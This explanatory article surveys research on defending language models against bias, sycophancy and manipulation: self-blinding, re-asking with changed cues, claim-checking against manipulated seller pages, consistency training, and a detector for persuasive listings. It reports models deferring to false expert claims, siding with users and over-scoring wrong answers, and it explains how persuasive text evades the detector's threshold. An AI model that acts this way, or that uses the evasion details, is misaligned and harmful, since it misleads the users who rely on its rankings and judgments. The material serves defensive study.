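A label that could bias a model has to be removed before the model reads it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether a model can ignore what it has already read. They gave 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B, both since replaced. Each decision came in eight versions with different combinations of race and gender, and in a blind version that mentioned neither.

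Adding race and gender moved the log-odds of a "yes" by an average of 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. When the models were asked to estimate what they would have decided without these details, their answers differed even more from those they gave when the details were left out, by 5.46 for Qwen and 9.24 for GPT-4.1. In one scholarship scenario, this request turned GPT-4.1's preference for men into a larger preference for women. Some of the added difference may come from the extra instruction, which wasn't in the prompt that left the details out. A large shift in log-odds also doesn't always change the decision, because a model that is nearly certain can become more so.

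Putting a cleaned version of the scenario into the same conversation only partly worked. The models no longer showed a detectable preference for any race or gender, but their answers still differed from the blind ones by 3.81 and 7.25.

Christian and Mazor then let the models send a question to a fresh copy of themselves that had not seen the details. When the researchers supplied answers from properly blinded copies, the models mostly adopted them, and agreement with users' opinions also fell sharply. In a minority of cases, the models overrode the blind answer in the user's favour. When the models could choose whether to consult a copy, they did so in at most 35% of cases, even when told to ignore race and gender. Qwen's messages to its copy often still revealed gender by including "he" or "she". Ordinary software that removes the details and consults a copy every time would be more dependable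 than leaving these steps to the model.

### Revealing facts in stages

Forensic laboratories face the same problem with human examiners. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, some laboratories give fingerprint examiners the prints but no other information about the investigation. Critics argue that context makes decisions more accurate. In response, the article cites a mathematical analysis by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant facts lead examiners to accept weaker matches, and the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly.

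Examiners sometimes need facts that could bias them. *Biased and Biasing* describes a procedure for such cases called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene before learning anything about the suspect, then moves from the most objective information to the least. A detective using it would watch camera footage before reading eyewitness statements. The FBI's laboratory moved towards this order partly because of an official inquiry into a case in which it wrongly linked the fingerprint of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The inquiry had pointed to circular reasoning by the examiners.

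In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) found that staging did not protect human assessors. The 308 participants, most of whom had never assessed an offender's risk, read about a fictional man convicted of raping a colleague. They filled in part of a standard scale that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. All then learned that the correct result was a below-average risk, and said how closely their own assessment would follow it.

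Some participants also read facts that the scale doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim. Among those who never saw these facts, 48% departed from the scale's result, compared with 76% of those who saw them at the start and 72% of those who saw them only after completing the scale. Nearly all the departures were towards a higher risk.

Staging could protect only the work that participants did before they saw the facts. They still had to make the final assessment with the facts in mind. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that the full procedure would have excluded irrelevant facts altogether. Oberlader and Verschuere reply in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025) that forensic psychologists have little guidance on what counts as relevant, and that German law requires them to assess each case individually. Oberlader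 and Verschuere agree that they tested only one element of the procedure, and that professionals might respond differently. The evidence against staging was also weaker when they left out the quarter of participants who had filled in the scale incorrectly.

The early verdict is the useful part of staging for an assistant. Software could record the model's verdict before it sees a label or a suspect's history, and show it next to the later one. The early verdict should come from a separate conversation, because asking GPT-4o for a rating halfway through a criminal case changed its final rating.

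### Asking again with the cue changed

A user who can't decide whether to hide a label can ask with and without it and compare the answers. Suppose an investor will lend to a company only if it has at least a 75% chance of repaying. The assistant reads the company's accounts and the sentence "A leading analyst considers this company safe." In five separate conversations, it puts the chance of repayment between 82% and 88%, with an average of 85%, so the investor would lend.

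The investor then deletes the sentence and asks five more times. The average falls to 60%, and no answer is above 64%, so the drop is much larger than the ordinary variation between runs. When the investor changes the sentence to say that the analyst considers the company unsafe, the average is 25%. Reversing the order of the documents makes almost no difference. The investor now knows that the answer depends on the analyst's verdict, not on the accounts or their order.

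The next step is to check whether the verdict deserves that much influence. A probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1, and 85% to odds of about 5.7 to 1, so the favourable sentence multiplied the odds by about 3.8. That would be right if this analyst was 3.8 times as likely to call a sound company safe as one that later defaulted. If the investor looks up the analyst and finds no such person, the sentence should not change the odds. The chance then stays at 60%, and the investor doesn't lend. If a real analyst had called 80% of sound companies safe and 40% of failing ones, the sentence should double the odds to 3 to 1. That is a 75% chance, at which the investor could just about justify lending.

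The AlphaGalileo release gives similar advice, but suggests that a changed result probably means bias. That is true when the author's nationality causes the change. But an analyst's good record should change the result somewhat, and the comparison only measures by how much it does.

This method took 20 questions where most people would ask one. It can be worthwhile for a loan or a criminal case, but few people will do it for a small purchase. It also can't detect an error that all the versions share, so the answers may agree perfectly even if the accounts are false.

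To guard against missing evidence, the investor could instead follow up by asking the assistant to search for signs that the company will fail to pay, since one opposing argument often undid most of the effect of a one-sided selection. This works only if someone has published the opposing evidence and the search can find it.

### Warning the model

A warning is easy to add to a prompt. Christian and Mazor tested two, one telling the models not to discriminate and the other telling them to ignore race and gender. Both instructions partly reduced the average preference for particular groups, but both models continued to favour Black people. The instructions also moved individual answers further from those the models gave when race and gender were hidden. For GPT-4.1, the average distance rose from 3.85 to 4.85 with the first instruction and 4.64 with the second.

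Warnings also failed to remove the effect of empty claims in exam answers. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, asked model judges to score solutions to mathematics problems from 0 to 5. Every solution contained a deliberate error. The researchers then added an irrelevant sentence, such as a claim that an expert had checked the solution. They report full results for four judges on six sets of problems. With no warning in the prompt, the claim of expert approval raised the average score in 18 of these 24 combinations. A plea for sympathy did so in only 7, so the increase didn't come merely from adding a sentence.

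Where the expert's approval raised scores, the average increase was only 2.5%, or less than a tenth of a point on a score of 3.6. The high starting scores are arguably a bigger problem, since all the solutions were wrong. Hwang and colleagues found that some warning prompts reduced the effect of persuasive language in general, but much of the effect remained. The models used as judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

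A stronger warning can also make a model ignore good advice. With the one-line warning in Brown and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed fewer false expert notes but also corrected fewer of its own mistakes when the notes were true.

### Checking claims before ranking

Instructions work better when they give the model a specific task. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a general warning with a requirement to check the evidence. They wrote 600 shopping requests for products such as baby monitors, office chairs and meeting software, and collected real sources about the candidate products. They then rewrote one seller's page to promote a product that was a worse fit than the best choice or failed a firm requirement, while keeping all the other sources truthful. For example, a page might claim that the cheapest plan includes a login feature, while a separate pricing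 page shows that it doesn't.

The table shows the share of cases in which the promoted product reached the top three, averaged over eight realistic kinds of manipulation. In the first column of results, the seller's page had the same format but was truthful.

| Model | Truthful page | Manipulated page | With a general warning | With a check of each claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 64.5% | 49.9% |
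| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 67.3% | 39.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% | 88.2% | 73.2% |

One defence was a general warning to require clear support for important claims and to remain uncertain when sources disagreed. Another was a check that made the model list the supporting and conflicting evidence for each important claim before it ranked anything. The check cut the promoted product's success rate by 18 to 39 percentage points, compared with 3 to 15 for the warning. Even with the check, the product reached the top three far more often than it did with a truthful page. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, was somewhat harder to mislead, with a success rate of 72.6% for the promoted product without any defence.

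Telling the models to ignore instructions hidden in the sources changed the results by at most 3 points in either direction. Most of the manipulated pages contained no instructions, only false or incomplete evidence. Asking for a reason and citations for each recommendation helped Gemma but made the other two models recommend the promoted product slightly more often. It also made all three models' rankings worse overall, so citations don't necessarily make an answer safer.

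Recognising a promoted product's flaw often did not keep the product out of the top three. In a closer look at Gemma's answers, the product ranked there in 93% of answers that missed the flaw and 59% of those that recognised it. The judges that found decisive evidence but still deferred to an expert's false note failed similarly.

With the check, the weakest model, Devstral, included at least one of the best products in its top three less often (43.4% of cases, down from 47.9%), while the other two models improved. GPT-5.5 wrote the manipulated pages and decided which products fitted each request, though people audited 60 of the cases. The check would probably help less when no truthful source contradicts the seller, as with the invented wristband.

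### Training for even-handed answers

A developer can also change the model itself, for example by removing an internal direction or by training the model to treat opposing subjects alike. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for slant by comparing answers to matched requests, such as one to criticise Christianity and one to criticise Islam. In the paper's example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write what it called a blanket attack on Islam, offering instead a narrower critique of particular laws and movements. Either answer might look reasonable to someone who had not read the other.

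The researchers use two scores. One measures whether the tone and framing are balanced across a pair, and the other measures whether the model gives real help with each request. A model could score well on balance by hedging on everything, or on help by writing whatever slanted text the user wanted, but it would then score badly on the other measure.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for answers that score well. They used about 500 prompts for each goal. To train for balance, they had another model write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. A judge then placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 to 5 between these two, and the midpoint, 3, earned the highest reward. They multiplied this reward by a reward for helpfulness, so a useless answer earned nothing however balanced it was.

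| Model | Balance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |

The trained model beat every leading model in the test on both scores. On a separate set of paired requests written by other researchers, its score rose from 82% to 98%. Prompting Claude models with Anthropic's published instruction on even-handedness helped much less. It made them more balanced but less helpful, so the average of the two scores barely changed.

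AI models judged the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them during training and GPT-5.5 scored the final results, both using the same list of manipulation techniques. The training also depends on the two sample answers for each topic. If one was more extreme than the other, the trained model would have learned a skewed midpoint. The 50 pairs of topics come mainly from American and Western politics.

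Neither score measures whether an answer is true. A midpoint between left and right may be a sensible aim on a question of values, but on a factual question one side may be wrong. Phan and colleagues say the method is meant to leave points of consensus alone.

The training reduces a slant that the model already has. The researchers did not test whether it makes a model harder to sway with propaganda, a loaded question or a one-sided set of documents. They suggest, but did not test, using the same approach against sycophancy, with one sample answer that flatters the user and one that contradicts them.

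### Detecting manipulative listings

Platforms can try to catch manipulative text before it affects a ranking. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for product listings written to persuade the assistant instead of describing the product. A model judge scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasive techniques: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads to a verdict. Two simpler filters check for meaningless strings and exaggerated relevance. The system moves any listing it flags to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason.

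One strong technique is enough for a flag. If the highest of the five scores is m, and m is at least 0.65, the listing receives a total of at least

0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65)

and the system flags totals of 0.55 or more. A highest score of 0.7 gives 0.53, which passes unless the other techniques raise the total. A highest score of 0.8 gives 0.59, which doesn't pass. This rule makes the decision easy to explain to a seller, but a listing that uses several techniques mildly will usually escape.

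Yu and colleagues tested the detector on 1,152 texts made with CORE, the trial-and-error method that had moved products from last place to first. It caught 89.6% of the texts that supplied reasoning for the assistant and 96.2% of the invented reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted their target into the top three.

A platform could instead paraphrase or shorten every listing. On a smaller set of attacks, shortening and the detector each blocked 104 of the 105 that had succeeded, and paraphrasing blocked 98. But paraphrasing and shortening changed every honest listing and pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for the detector.

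Even a low rate of false alarms matters in a large catalogue. If 1% of 10,000 listings were manipulative and the detector caught 93% of those, it would flag 93 manipulative listings and about 119 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged listings would be honest. If 10% of the listings were manipulative, only about a tenth of the flagged listings would be honest. More than half of the false alarms in the test disappeared when the researchers left out the score for appeals to authority, so honest sellers with several genuine certificates or endorsements may be the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

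The detector did much worse on text that doesn't argue openly. It caught 70% of rewrites with invented quotations, but only about 3% of those with added statistics and 2% with a more authoritative tone. It missed almost every listing that claimed to suit all uses. These texts also gained far less than the CORE texts, so the detector worked best against the most effective attacks in the study. On web pages about subjects such as health and law, it caught only 50% of the reasoning texts and 77% of the invented reviews.

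An attacker who knows how the detector works could also adapt. When Yu and colleagues shortened the CORE texts to the length of an honest listing, fewer than one in five reached the top three, down from about half. At its normal setting, the detector stopped few of those that still succeeded. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts, which may have made detection easier. TopCited.ai, a company listed among the researchers' affiliations, already uses the system, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

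### Human review

The AlphaGalileo release recommends that a person check an AI's conclusions in decisions that affect people, but it doesn't report a test of such a check. The person has to correct skewed conclusions and leave sound ones alone.

Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment is relevant to the second task, although its participants were assessing a statistical scale, not a language model. They knew the scale's correct result, but many still replaced it with a higher estimate. Those who had read about the man's lack of empathy did so more often, and they usually cited such facts as their reason. A human reviewer can therefore add bias to an unbiased assessment.

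Experts can be swayed too. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their previous judgments about the same prints after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. A model's verdict could influence a reviewer in the same way if the reviewer reads it before looking at the evidence.

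None of these experiments measured how often reviewers notice that a cue has skewed an AI's conclusion. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers a mix of sound and skewed conclusions and counting both the errors they correct and the sound conclusions they wrongly change. The model's explanation may not help reviewers much, because models often don't mention the label that swayed them. Reviewers would probably do better if they had the original documents and wrote down their own verdict before reading the model's. But staging failed in the risk assessments, so this approach is worth testing before anyone relies on it.

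### Rules in force and rules to come

Google now treats attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in Google Search as spam. Sites that break its spam policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policies also ban text hidden from human readers and large numbers of pages produced mainly to influence rankings. These rules seem to cover an invented ranking of hot-dog eaters, a page with invisible instructions and a mass campaign for a wristband that doesn't exist.

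The policies apply to Google Search, so they can't stop a "Summarize with AI" link from storing a note in another company's assistant. A separate rule restricts outside companies from publishing on a well-known site mainly to benefit from its ranking, but it exempts press release services. Some of the doubtful medical and financial recommendations that the BBC's reporter found came from press releases. The general ban on manipulation could still apply to these, if Google can tell a misleading release from an ordinary one. Google doesn't state how often it detects violations, so it's unclear how well it enforces the ban.

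Publicity has some effect even without a rule. After the Chinese broadcast about the wristband, most chatbots stopped presenting it as real, but sellers of the service kept offering it under milder descriptions.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if police or prosecutors use them to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. From December 2027, these systems will have to meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The people who oversee them must be able to recognise the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. These duties won't bind police in England, where forces are already trying out tools that write witness statements. The Act's list of high-risk uses also doesn't include product recommendations.

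Two other ideas are only proposals, and nothing obliges companies to adopt them. Germani and Spitale want transparency about how AI evaluates information before anyone uses AI in sensitive settings. Phan and colleagues want developers to test models for political consistency before releasing them.

| Safeguard | Kind of influence | Result in tests | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the label | Authority cues, nationality, the user's opinion | Removes the label's effect if the model never sees it | Also hides reliable sources |
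| Revealing facts in stages | Irrelevant facts | Did not protect lay assessors' final judgments | Untested with professionals in this setting |
| Asking again with the cue changed | Authority cues, order, wording | Measures the shift on a single question | Many repeated questions; can't detect errors shared by all versions |
| Searching for the other side | Selective evidence | One opposing argument often undid most of the shift | Fails if nobody has published the other side |
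| General warning | Authority cues, misleading pages | Cut promotion of flawed products by 3 to 15 points | Can weaken the response to true advice |
| Checking each claim | False claims, omitted drawbacks | Cut promotion of flawed products by 18 to 39 points | The product still reached the top three in 39% to 73% of cases |
| Consistency training | The model's own political slant | Raised balance from 21% to 62% | Untested against outside influence |
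| Detecting persuasive text | Fake reviews, guided reasoning | Caught 90% to 96%, with 1.2% false alarms | Misses most invented statistics and can demote honest sellers |
| Human review | Any kind, in principle | People often overruled a sound score | Little evidence on whether reviewers notice skewed AI conclusions |
| Platform and legal rules | Deliberate manipulation, unreliable police tools | No measured effect | Limited reach; some duties start only in December 2027 |
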